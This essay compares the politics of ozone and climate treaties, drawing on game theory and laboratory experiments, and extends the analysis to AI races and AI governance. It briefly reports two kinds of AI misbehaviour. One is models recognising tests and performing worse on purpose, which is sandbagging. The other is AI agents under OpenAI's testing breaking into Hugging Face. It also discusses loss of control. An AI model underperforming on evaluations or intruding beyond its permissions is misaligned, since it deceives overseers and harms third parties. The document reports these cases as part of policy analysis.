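The estimates for Kyoto are less certain because they depend heavily on how much weight economists give to later generations and unlikely disasters, but they fit what American politicians did. Barrett noted in 1998 that several senators wanted a vote on the treaty only so that they could reject it. Kyoto, like Montreal, needed a minimum number of ratifications to take effect, but it did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out. The United States therefore faced no penalty when the treaty took effect without it in 2005.

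### Experts or payoffs?

Peter Haas, who developed the theory of epistemic communities, thought experts were decisive. His *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) describes how atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence, took it to governments and CFC makers, and helped them write their policies. Haas argued that this network influenced the timing and strictness of the controls.

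Haas's account explains why the United States was pressing for strict limits before anyone had shown why the ozone hole formed. Robert Watson of NASA organised the 1985 international assessment, and Benedick led the American delegation. Both appear in *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of Haas's network. This is also a weakness in the theory, because if the network includes the chief negotiator, its influence on American policy is partly true by definition. Much of the history also comes from people who took part and may overrate their own role. For example, the special issue that Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015) introduced was written by scientists, diplomats, regulators and activists closely involved in protecting ozone.

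Haas's account explains Britain less well. British scientists discovered the hole, but their government was slower than the American government to accept limits on CFCs. On greenhouse gases, Britain supported limits and the United States usually opposed them, as Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan point out in a comment on Sunstein's article. Both governments could read the same research. Sunstein attributes the reversal to what each country thought it would gain and lose at home. Haas's theory also doesn't explain why China and India waited for the fund, or why similar experts, including Watson, who chaired the IPCC from 1997 to 2002, achieved less on climate.

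Barrett's account explains these cases and the treaty's universal membership well, but it is weaker on timing. CFCs were as harmful in 1980 as in 1987, and in both years the American government had far more to gain from controls than they would cost, yet it pressed for a treaty only in the second half of the decade. Governments first had to learn about the payoffs, and the EPA could not have estimated future skin cancers without the chemists' work. Some officials in the Reagan administration also opposed strict controls, so the American interest was not obvious to everyone who had to act on it.

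Neither account gives companies a large role. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that business was central to the outcome because ozone depletion was suited to a technological solution. Governments forced companies to innovate, but they could be so strict partly because companies controlled the technology and were willing to develop it. His argument helps explain why nobody's payoffs were fixed. When diplomats met in Montreal, many substitutes were not yet on sale, and the treaty created the market that made them worth producing.

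The accounts are largely compatible. Scientists told governments what was at stake, and the stakes were large enough to make strong action attractive to the United States. The treaty then made action attractive to countries that had less to gain. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, so climate negotiators had no small group of producers ready to sell a replacement, and trade limits would have had to cover almost everything countries make.

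### How much did negotiators need to know?

Governments knew less about ozone loss when they agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 than they knew about global warming when they met in Kyoto ten years later, but they did more about ozone. In 1987 negotiators understood how CFCs could destroy ozone and had measurements showing that CFCs were building up, but forecasts of ozone loss had changed several times in a decade. Scientists had not yet agreed on the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole or confirmed ozone loss over the places where most people live. By the time of Kyoto, scientists had measured global warming, and the IPCC had found a "discernible" human influence on the climate.

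The American figures show why certainty mattered so little. Cutting CFCs, even if the United States acted alone, was estimated to cost it $21 billion and bring $1,373 billion in benefits if the theory was right, so it was worth doing if the theory had more than about a 1.5 per cent chance of being right. The Kyoto estimates already assume that humans are warming the planet, and they still show a net loss for the United States. More confidence in the cause of warming could not have changed that result, though evidence of greater damage or cheaper ways to cut emissions could have.

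Negotiators had to know which chemicals to control and roughly what was at stake. They could leave the rest until later because they had agreed to review the limits regularly. They tightened the limits in 1990 and 1992 as the evidence grew stronger and substitutes became available.

The Montreal Protocol is only weak evidence that governments should act before the science is settled, though people often cite it as proof. The aircraft results came two weeks after the signing and the evidence of wider losses came six months after it, so waiting for both would have delayed governments by less than a year.

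## When does better knowledge help countries cooperate, and when does it not?

The expected benefits of controlling CFCs were so large that the American government could justify acting even if the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer was probably wrong. With most problems the costs and benefits are closer, and cooperation can depend on what governments know about the danger and about each other. Economists study this with games in which each player chooses how much to contribute and everyone's choices together determine the result. Better information keeps cooperation from breaking down in some of these games and causes it to break down in others.

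### A danger with a known edge

Suppose ten countries face a shared disaster. Each can contribute up to 20 units of effort at a cost of 1 a unit, and each loses 30 if the total falls short of a threshold. Everyone knows that the threshold is 100. If each country gives 10, they just avoid the disaster. If one country gives less, it saves at most 10 but loses 30. No country gains by changing its contribution alone, so economists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium.

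In another equilibrium, nobody contributes anything. A single country can supply at most 20 of the 100 units, so its effort is wasted if the others do nothing. All ten prefer the outcome in which each contributes 10, and they only have to convince each other that they will all do so. Economists call this a coordination game. It is easier to solve than the problem of the potholed lane, where each household did better by not paying, whatever its neighbours did.

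Now suppose scientists know only that the threshold lies somewhere between 50 and 150, with every value equally likely. To be safe, each country must give 15, which is still less than the 30 it would lose in a disaster. But a country that gives 14 instead saves 1 and raises the chance of disaster from zero to only 1 per cent, which adds 0.3 to its expected loss. The same reasoning applies to every further unit and to all ten countries, so nobody gives anything and the disaster is certain. Each unit withheld adds 3 to the group's expected loss, but only 0.3 of that falls on the country that withholds it.

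The loss and the average threshold are the same in both versions. With a known threshold, a country that falls one unit short triggers the whole loss, so, as Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". The same shortfall only slightly raises the chance of that loss when the threshold is uncertain.

Scientists can restore cooperation by narrowing the range enough, even if they don't find the exact threshold. If the range is 30 units wide, say from 85 to 115, each missing unit raises the risk of disaster by one-thirtieth. That adds 1 to a country's expected loss, exactly what the country saves by not contributing the unit. With any narrower range, each country does better by contributing as long as the others do. Cooperation can also hold with the original range if the disaster would cost each country more than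 100, because each missing unit then adds 1 per cent of that cost to the expected loss, which is more than the 1 saved.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss is much less harmful to cooperation. If the threshold is 100 and the loss could be anything from 20 to 40, a country that gives nothing saves its share of 10 but loses at least 20, so it still does better by contributing.

### Testing the game on students

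Scott Barrett, the economist who explained the ozone treaty by its incentives, tested these predictions with Astrid Dannenberg in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). In their experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each version of the game.

Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. Each student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and stood for ordinary emission cuts, while the next ten cost €1 each and stood for expensive measures such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip bought paid each member 5 cents, which represented the benefit of slightly slower warming. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Students also received €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so nobody went home in debt.

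Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding. They practised five times with different partners and then played once for real. The instructions did not mention climate change.

When the students knew they needed 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached the target. In each of the other two, a single student gave far less than pledged. When the students knew the threshold but not the exact loss, which could be anything between €10 and €20, all ten groups succeeded.

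Groups gave much less when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Ten groups played this version with a fixed loss and ten with an uncertain one. Sixteen of the twenty gave so little that the loss was certain. The other four reduced its probability to between 80 and 93 per cent, but all of them lost when a computerised spinning wheel picked the actual threshold. On average, the groups with a fixed loss gave 77 chips, about half of what the groups with a known threshold gave.

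The students also broke their pledges far more often when the threshold was uncertain. When it was known, 98 per cent gave at least as much as they had pledged. When it was uncertain and the loss was fixed, 82 per cent gave less than they had pledged, even though their groups had proposed higher targets. Barrett and Dannenberg saw the same pattern in the climate talks, where countries agreed at Copenhagen to stay below 2°C and then pledged too little to meet that goal.

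All the students in a group had the same correct information about the threshold. They watched the wheel that would pick it, and their answers afterwards suggested that they understood the odds. No scientific panel could hope to get governments to agree so completely. The groups failed anyway, because nobody knew exactly where the threshold would fall, so a student who gave a little less faced no clear penalty.

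Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how uncertain the threshold can be before cooperation breaks down. They kept the average threshold at 150 chips and varied the range around it. In theory, the widest range that allows cooperation is the loss (€15) divided by the net cost of an expensive chip (95 cents), or about 16 chips.

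| Threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average chips given (needed for safety) | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 151 (150) | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 154 (155) | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 117 (160) | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 113 (165) | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 77 (200) | 18% |

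The top and bottom rows reuse groups from the first experiment, so 300 of the 500 students were new. In the 145–155 version, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still cut its probability to between 20 and 70 per cent. Cooperation collapsed beyond the predicted line. With ten groups in each row, the exact shares could easily differ in a repeat of the experiment, but the gap between the second and third rows is hard to explain by chance.

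These results suggest that the benefits of research may not grow steadily as uncertainty shrinks. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removed four-fifths of the uncertainty but did not help any group avoid the loss. The students did give 117 chips instead of 77, which would at least have slowed warming in the real climate.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews research finding that an uncertain threshold still does more for cooperation than no threshold at all. Talk of "dangerous" warming may therefore have led governments to cut emissions more than talk of gradual warming would have. Unlike the students, however, real negotiators have nobody who can tell them the odds for each possible threshold. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that some experiments have found that groups do even worse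 without the odds, while others have found no significant difference.

### Are students with €11 like governments?

The small sums in the experiment matter less than they seem to. In the theory, behaviour depends on the ratio between the loss and the cost of preventing it, so multiplying every amount by a billion changes nothing. But the ratio in the experiment could be very different from the one governments face. The students stood to lose €15 and could spend up to €11. A government that expected crossing the threshold to ruin its country would have a reason to act even if scientists could give only a wide range for where the threshold lies.

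Evidence about severity can therefore help countries cooperate. In the ten-country example, finding that the disaster would cost each country 120, not 30, would restore cooperation, even if countries knew no more about the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg showed that uncertainty around an average loss of €15 made no difference, but they did not test the effect of raising the average.

Using students is a more serious weakness. Most students in the groups with an uncertain threshold gave something, although the theory predicts that purely self-interested players would give nothing. They were also spending money they had just received. A minister spends taxpayers' money and may lose office for raising the price of fuel, so governments might well give less, though nobody has run the experiment with ministers.

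The known threshold was easy to reach because the students were all alike. Each of the ten needed to give 15 chips, and more than half gave exactly that. Countries differ in wealth, past emissions and exposure to harm, so they could agree on the threshold and still argue, as they do now, about how much each should do.

Cooperation is in some ways easier for governments than it was for the students, who played once, anonymously, and couldn't punish cheating. Governments meet every year and trade with each other all the time. Barrett and Dannenberg left out enforcement on purpose, to see how much fear of the threshold alone would make players cooperate. They concluded that where this fear isn't enough, negotiators should build the penalty into the treaty. Their examples are the trade limits in the ozone treaty and the rules on oil tankers, which set a technical standard that benefited each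 country more as others adopted it.

Barrett and Dannenberg were sceptical that science could locate climate thresholds precisely enough, because they thought the uncertainty was largely irreducible. One estimate they used put the tipping point for the polar ice sheets anywhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. Researchers hope to detect early warning signals of an approaching tipping point, but Barrett and Dannenberg cautioned that such signals can be false alarms or fail to appear, and that even a correct one may come too late for emission cuts to work.

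### Finding out who wins and who loses

Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, contrast two views of how uncertainty affects cooperation. The political scientist Oran Young argued that uncertainty makes agreement easier because countries don't yet know if they will win or lose, an idea often called the veil of uncertainty. People insure their houses for a similar reason, because they don't know whose will burn. The economist Richard Cooper thought that countries come together only after most of the uncertainty has gone.

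Accurate information can prevent a treaty that every country expected to benefit from. Suppose three countries are considering a treaty that takes effect only if all of them sign. It would cost each country 8. Two countries would get benefits of 14 each and the third would get 2, but nobody knows which country is which. Each country can expect an average benefit of 10, which is more than the cost, so all three sign. If scientists first work out who gets what, the country that would get only 2 refuses and the treaty fails.

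In a 1998 model by the economists Seong-lin Na and Hyun Song Shin, all three countries joined an agreement when they knew only its total benefit. When they learned beforehand how the benefit would be divided, at most two joined. Kolstad and Ulph, who describe the model, point out that the result depends on having so few countries, because in that kind of model no more than three would ever join.

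Kolstad and Ulph studied a different kind of learning, in which the damage from pollution is the same for every country but could be high or low. In their model, because of how free riding limits the size of agreements, learning which it is usually leaves the world worse off, even though no country learns that it is a winner or a loser.

A simplified version with twenty countries shows why. Cutting pollution costs a country 11. Each cut saves every country, including the one that makes it, 6 if damage is high and 2 if damage is low. Countries that sign a treaty cut pollution only if the benefit to them as a group exceeds the cost. With high damage, two countries are enough, because each cut is worth 12 to the pair. Neither will leave, since the other would then stop cutting. A third country has no reason to join, since it would spend 11 to gain an extra 6. With low damage, it takes six countries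 to make each cut worth 12 to the group.

| | Each cut spares every country | Countries that sign | Net gain for all twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| They learn that damage is high | 6 | 2 | 218 |
| They learn that damage is low | 2 | 6 | 174 |
| Average if they learn, with equal odds | | 4 | 196 |
| They sign without learning | 4 on average | 3 | 207 |

On average, learning brings in more signatories but produces a smaller gain, because most countries stay out when cuts are worth the most and many join when cuts are worth little. The effect is small in this example, and its size depends on the numbers chosen, but it shows that counting signatures is a poor way to judge whether better science has helped a treaty.

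Finus and Pintassilgo (2009), in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning*, accept that ignorance can help but argue that it does so only in exceptional conditions. They also propose a mechanism that weakens, and can even reverse, the harmful effect of learning. In the three-country example, compensation would be enough. The two winners each gain 6 from the treaty, so together they can pay the third country 7 and leave all three better off.

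This is close to what happened over ozone, when China and India joined the agreement after rich countries agreed to pay. Finance therefore matters more as knowledge about individual countries improves. The effect of such knowledge may also help explain, along with embarrassment, why governments cut comparisons between groups of countries from the IPCC's 2014 summary. By then, however, there was already little uncertainty about who would lose. Even without an assessment, small islands knew they would lose land and oil exporters knew they would lose income.

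### Knowing how close a rival is

Governments or companies in a race may want to know less about each other's progress than about the danger itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (all precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

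The winner's AI then works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. If the winner took 70 per cent of the possible precautions, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it. Its value to the losers depends on their "enmity" towards the winner. With no enmity they are as happy as if they had won, and with full enmity losing is as bad as a disaster.

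Suppose two teams with full enmity have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and both know these numbers. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so if the leader takes every precaution, it scores 0.5. Its rival can then win with a safety level just under 0.7, which it prefers to losing. The leader responds by cutting its precautions, its rival cuts further, and this continues until the leader's safety level equals its lead, 0.3. The leader then scores 1.2, which its rival could match only by taking no precautions, making disaster certain. The leader wins, with a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe.

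If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can assume they are probably ahead and be careful. With capabilities between 0 and 2, the leader in this example would choose a safety level of 0.75. Weak teams cut corners on safety, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, so unsafe teams win less often. If the teams don't even know their own capability, each expects to win half the time and would gain too little from cutting corners to justify the risk.

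The table gives the overall chance of disaster for two teams, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Spread of capability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Full | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 2 | Half | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0 to 1 | Half | 0% | 56% | 42% |

People who cite the paper often leave out the exception in the last row. When enmity is moderate and precautions matter much more than capability, it is safer for the teams to know each other's strength than to know only their own. Lower enmity also reduces the danger in every column that shows any danger, so making rivals less hostile is a more reliable remedy than keeping them ignorant.

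One model of a technology race assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, which makes a small lead extremely valuable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. In its model, sharing information about capabilities is more dangerous than keeping it private only when a small lead nearly decides the race. When luck matters more, openness is safer, because a country that learns it is far behind often stops trying to catch up.

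Secrecy fed the missile race during the Cold War. In the 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles but kept the real numbers secret. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But accurate knowledge can also speed up a race if it shows that a close rival is ahead. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States launched a satellite of its own within four months.

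These cases fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they don't test it. Another illustration is Albert Einstein's statement after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

In the race model, the harm comes from knowing who is ahead and by how little. The model assumes that everyone already knows exactly how precautions affect the chance of disaster, so its results don't imply that research into the dangers of AI is harmful. An international report on AI could contain both kinds of information, for example by describing a new hazard and comparing the leading countries' progress.

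*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) compares racing with pausing for two states that could develop superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant work. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Pausing becomes rational for both states when they think the catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the prize. Confidence that superintelligence is feasible encourages racing, while moderate doubt makes pausing rational in more cases.

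In the paper's model, a convincing demonstration of the danger helps cooperation, while a convincing demonstration that the prize is within reach hurts it. A single experiment might demonstrate both. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Its numbers for catastrophe are also guesses, though the direction of the effects doesn't depend on the exact figure.

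### Knowing whether others keep their word

The ten countries with a known threshold of 100 also need to know whether the others will contribute. A country that expects one partner to give nothing can make up the shortfall by giving 20, which is still less than the 30 it would otherwise lose. If it expects two partners to give nothing, giving 20 would bring the total only to 90, so it does best to give nothing too. Doubts about two of nine partners can therefore prevent an agreement that all ten countries want. Reliable reports that everyone is contributing would remove those doubts.

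When the threshold is not known precisely, monitoring alone is not enough. Each country gains by contributing less even if it is sure that the others are contributing in full, so monitoring helps only when someone acts on the results, for instance by restricting trade with a country that cheats.

Security treaties seem to depend on the same kind of assurance. The political scientist Kaplow argued in a 2022 article on the nuclear non-proliferation regime that each member complies only as long as others do, and is often unsure whether they do. A treaty's track record helps reassure them. This suggests that a new agreement is most fragile in its first years, before it has a track record.

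In a laboratory version of the AI race, people also reacted strongly to what their rivals did. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired up participants who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's risk of a setback. The maximum risk was set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

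Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no detectable difference to people's choices, although it had been predicted to make them more careful. Participants' general taste for risk didn't explain their choices either. In the main analysis of 338 people, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so, and those who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

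Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the results need a fresh test. The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, unlike a disaster that affects everyone. But if the patterns hold, evidence about what a rival is doing would affect a government's behaviour more than a better estimate of the risk would.

Inspectors who confirm that a rival is keeping to a safety agreement may also find out how capable its systems are. Yet Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy about capabilities can get in the way of building trust. Negotiators could reduce this conflict between verification and secrecy by having inspectors report only whether a country has kept to the agreed limits.

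## Is governing AI the same kind of cooperation problem as climate change?

Governments have a reason to avoid binding limits on both emissions and AI, but with AI that reason is stronger and harder to remove. A government that neglects its climate targets saves money and still benefits from other countries' cuts, whereas one that keeps developing AI while its rivals hold back may gain power over them. In other ways AI looks like the easier problem, mainly because so few organisations build the most capable systems.

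| Feature | Climate change | Frontier AI | Easier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | Everyone who burns fossil fuel | A few developers, plus people who misuse their systems | AI |
| Who bears it | Everyone, poor countries most | Varies from one company's customers to all of humanity | Depends on the risk |
| Who must agree | Dozens of large emitters | The United States, China and a few chip-making countries | AI |
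| What a holdout gains | Lower costs, plus a share of the benefit from others' cuts | A lead it may keep for itself | Climate |
| Time from cause to harm | Decades or longer | Days to years | Mixed |
| Can anyone undo the damage? | Only slowly and at great cost | Developers can withdraw a closed model but not a published one | Neither |
| Can others check compliance? | Fuel use gives good estimates | Inspectors can count chips, but not easily see what they are doing | Climate |
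| Substitutes | Solar, wind, electric vehicles | Narrower AI systems, for some tasks | Climate |
| Side payments | Money for poorer countries | Access to AI for countries without it, but little to offer the leaders | Climate |

### Harms that cross borders

Climate change is a good analogy for AI from the viewpoint of countries that don't build it. The UN AI Panel reported in July 2026 that the global South is especially vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has fewer means to cope with attacks. Models also give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and developers' safeguards may miss a mobile-money scam in an East African language. Small islands face a similar unfairness with sea-level rise, but they take part in the UN climate talks. According to figures the panel cites, 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main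 discussions on governing AI.

Companies resist limits in both cases. A recent Chatham House analysis reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50 per cent, to $175 million, in the four years to 2025. It also reports that France and Germany got the EU to weaken its rules for foundation models, the large models behind most general-purpose AI, because they feared losing competitiveness. AI companies have more control over the evidence than oil companies had. University researchers could forecast warming as well as ExxonMobil without its permission, but government experts mostly see only the test results that AI developers choose to share.

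Early choices are hard to reverse in both cases. A coal plant can run for forty years. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can keep a copy, remove the safeguards and run the model, and the developer can't monitor or stop them. Late rules may also have to fit what the leading companies have already built.

AI can do damage much faster than greenhouse gases. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the evaluation group METR described a month later. This speed partly helps governments, because people can see who caused the harm, and the politicians who fund prevention may still be in office to see its benefits. But it leaves little time to negotiate. Governments took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol and another eight to bring it into force (Cihon, Maas and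 Kemp, 2020, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*), whereas ChatGPT has existed for only about four years.

### A few companies in two countries

In 2025, organisations in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, organisations in China 35, and the rest of the world 13, according to the UN AI Panel. Private companies built 91 per cent of them. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. By comparison, the two countries together emit somewhat less than half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide.

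The companies that supply AI developers are just as concentrated. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and NVIDIA in the United States designs them. At several steps in this chain, a single company has at least 80 per cent of the world market.

A deal on frontier AI could therefore need far fewer signatures than a climate treaty, and small groups tend to agree faster. Cihon and colleagues report that 19 countries took eight months in 1947 to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a cut of 38 per cent. The later talks also covered more subjects, so the number of countries doesn't explain the whole difference.

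But a deal with few possible signatories needs all the important ones. The Paris Agreement survived the American exit, and the other parties' emissions cuts still help limit warming. If the United States refused to join an agreement to limit frontier AI training, the agreement would leave out three-quarters of the relevant computing power. Cihon and colleagues warn that the states leading in AI may be the most averse to global rules. Climate negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that an American president could join without a Senate vote, and the United States left anyway. A similar concession on AI might leave a treaty with nothing to enforce.

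The number of developers may not stay small, because the cost of building a given capability tends to fall and newcomers can build on published models. *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* lists more diverse actors among the reasons why AI is harder to govern than the climate. That is already true of AI's users, over a billion of whom talk to a chatbot each week, but only a few companies train frontier models so far. A rule on training would therefore bind far fewer actors than a rule on use, which would have to reach almost everyone.

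### The fear of falling behind

Climate negotiators mostly worry that other countries won't do their share. If Germany cuts its emissions and another country doesn't, German industry may lose some business, but Germany doesn't become easier to invade or coerce. Governments think about AI differently because it may bring military and economic power. A country that pauses AI development alone gives up the benefits of continuing and may also face a stronger rival.

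In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and warns that a country may lose such a race, that the race may provoke a war, and that both sides may lose control of what they build. Talk of a race also affects domestic policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes governments that all say they support "responsible AI" but delay or dilute concrete limits because they want to stay ahead.

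How reasonable it is to fear losing an AI race depends on how much the winner would gain. A lead might not last, since rivals can steal models and copy methods. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could defeat the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent. If he is right, a country that falls behind would lose money and influence but could still defend itself, and the problem would be closer to ordinary trade competition. But governments have to act before anyone knows how large the winner's advantage would be.

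The expected benefits of AI also make it harder to win support for restraint. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner remarks that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, whereas AI's benefits are large and its developers actively pursue them. But fossil fuels already heat people's homes and run their cars, while limits on training more powerful models would leave existing AI systems in use. People would therefore give up possible gains rather than things they depend on, which may be politically easier than raising the price of petrol.

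### Counting chips and watching models

A country's fossil emissions are easy to estimate because coal, oil and gas are bulky goods that companies weigh, sell and pay tax on. An AI agreement could try to control the chips a country has, what it trains on them, and how the finished models behave, and each is harder to check than the one before.

Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to fuel. Inspectors can confirm the number and type of chips in a data centre through visits and continuous monitoring, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)*. A data centre with too few chips for a large training run would then need no further checks. But this exemption could become a loophole, because researchers are learning to spread one training run across many small sites.

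Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. The same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and shutting them all down would be very costly. Inspectors would therefore need a way to tell permitted work from forbidden work, ideally without seeing the model.

Behaviour is harder still to check. The UN AI Panel warns that models may recognise when someone is testing them and perform worse on purpose, so a model could pass a test for dangerous abilities and still have them. It is also unclear whether scientists can measure these dangers at all, and a developer may try to hide the results from a verifier.

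Errors in checking compliance matter more for AI than for climate change. If a country understates its emissions by 5 per cent, the climate barely changes, and scientists may find the error years later. But if a country secretly trains a much more capable model, its rivals could find out too late to respond. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so each side may overestimate its own strength and be more willing to risk war.

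The International Atomic Energy Agency combines site visits, cameras, satellite images, records of nuclear material and samples that can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance (2025)* recommends this layered system as a model for AI and credits it with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment sites and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. North Korea then left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb, so detection helps only if other countries can act on what inspectors find.

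Other weapons treaties have a weaker record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* notes that no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to demand a surprise inspection, and that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system. The Soviet Union signed the biological treaty but ran a huge secret weapons programme. In AI laboratories, as in biological ones, the same equipment can be used for both legitimate and forbidden work.

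### Which AI risks threaten the country that creates them?

Whether a country has its own reasons to limit AI depends on the risk.

| Risk | Who gets hurt | Does the developer's country gain from limiting itself? | Closest parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over a very capable system | Possibly everyone | Yes, if its leaders believe in the danger | Nuclear war |
| Smaller accidents | Often other companies and their customers | Partly | Cross-border pollution |
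| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | People in any country | Yes, where attacks could reach home | Spread of weapons materials |
| Lost jobs and income | Mainly workers where companies adopt AI | Yes, through domestic policy | Trade and tax policy |
| Military advantage | Rival states | No, because weakening rivals is the aim | Arms race |

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Roussel and colleagues call this a public cost, because it threatens the developer as much as its rival. Rich countries can protect themselves from some climate damage with sea walls and air conditioning, but nobody has a similar defence against a system that outwits everyone. The likelihood of such a disaster is disputed. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it is hard to be extremely confident either way.

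Smaller accidents don't give developers the same motive for caution. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another company suffered the intrusion. This part of AI safety is the most like climate change, because a developer that expects others to bear part of the harm from its mistakes will take too few precautions, as a factory does when the wind carries its smoke across a border.

Misuse of AI differs from climate change in how countries' efforts add up. If nine of ten equal emitters stop polluting, the world gets nine-tenths of the benefit. But if nine countries keep a dangerous model locked away and the tenth publishes the weights, criminals everywhere can use it. The success of an agreement against misuse therefore depends on the least careful country, whereas a climate agreement can do a lot of good with some countries missing.

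Job losses from AI need less international cooperation. The UN AI Panel cites research in which employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that national institutions shape the outcome, so governments can do much on their own. Taxes are an exception, because if AI moves income from workers to companies in a few countries, other governments may lose tax revenue that they can't recover alone.

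Military competition sets states against each other instead of giving them a shared problem, because a state wants AI weapons for the threat they pose to its rivals. Rivals can still agree on limits if the competition costs both sides too much or makes accidental war likely, but shared scientific findings about AI won't remove the conflict.

### Could the United States and China accept binding limits?

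Chatham House argues that enforceable agreements on AI are politically untenable for both the United States and China at present. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to bind them by treaty. China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Other countries won't push hard for such agreements, because many developing countries and middle powers care more about getting access to AI than about limiting it.

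The argument about the United States is insufficient because a treaty could bind Chinese companies, which American regulators can't do. An AI company facing strict rules at home might therefore want a treaty, as Du Pont did over CFCs. The argument about China rules out inspecting models but not counting chips. Chatham House's strongest point is about timing, since the Trump administration currently prefers to shield the industry from any regulation.

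Researchers who think a shared danger could be enough for cooperation have a different view of what each side wants. In a free-riding problem, each side would most like to race while the other holds back. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* instead ranks mutual restraint first, above racing alone, because even the winner of a race might lose control of its system. Each side would then hold back if it trusted the other to do so. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether leaders would prefer that nobody builds superintelligence or that they build it themselves.

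*The Manhattan Trap (2025)* illustrates the role of trust with an imagined American decision. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of a loss of control that threatens human survival, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build it, with a result the United States considers equally bad. Counting only these disasters, building is safer. But if an agreement with good checks convinced Americans that the chance of China going ahead was only 5 per cent, holding back would be safer. Similar reassurance would not persuade a household that hopes its neighbours will repair a shared lane, because it would still be better off leaving the work to them.

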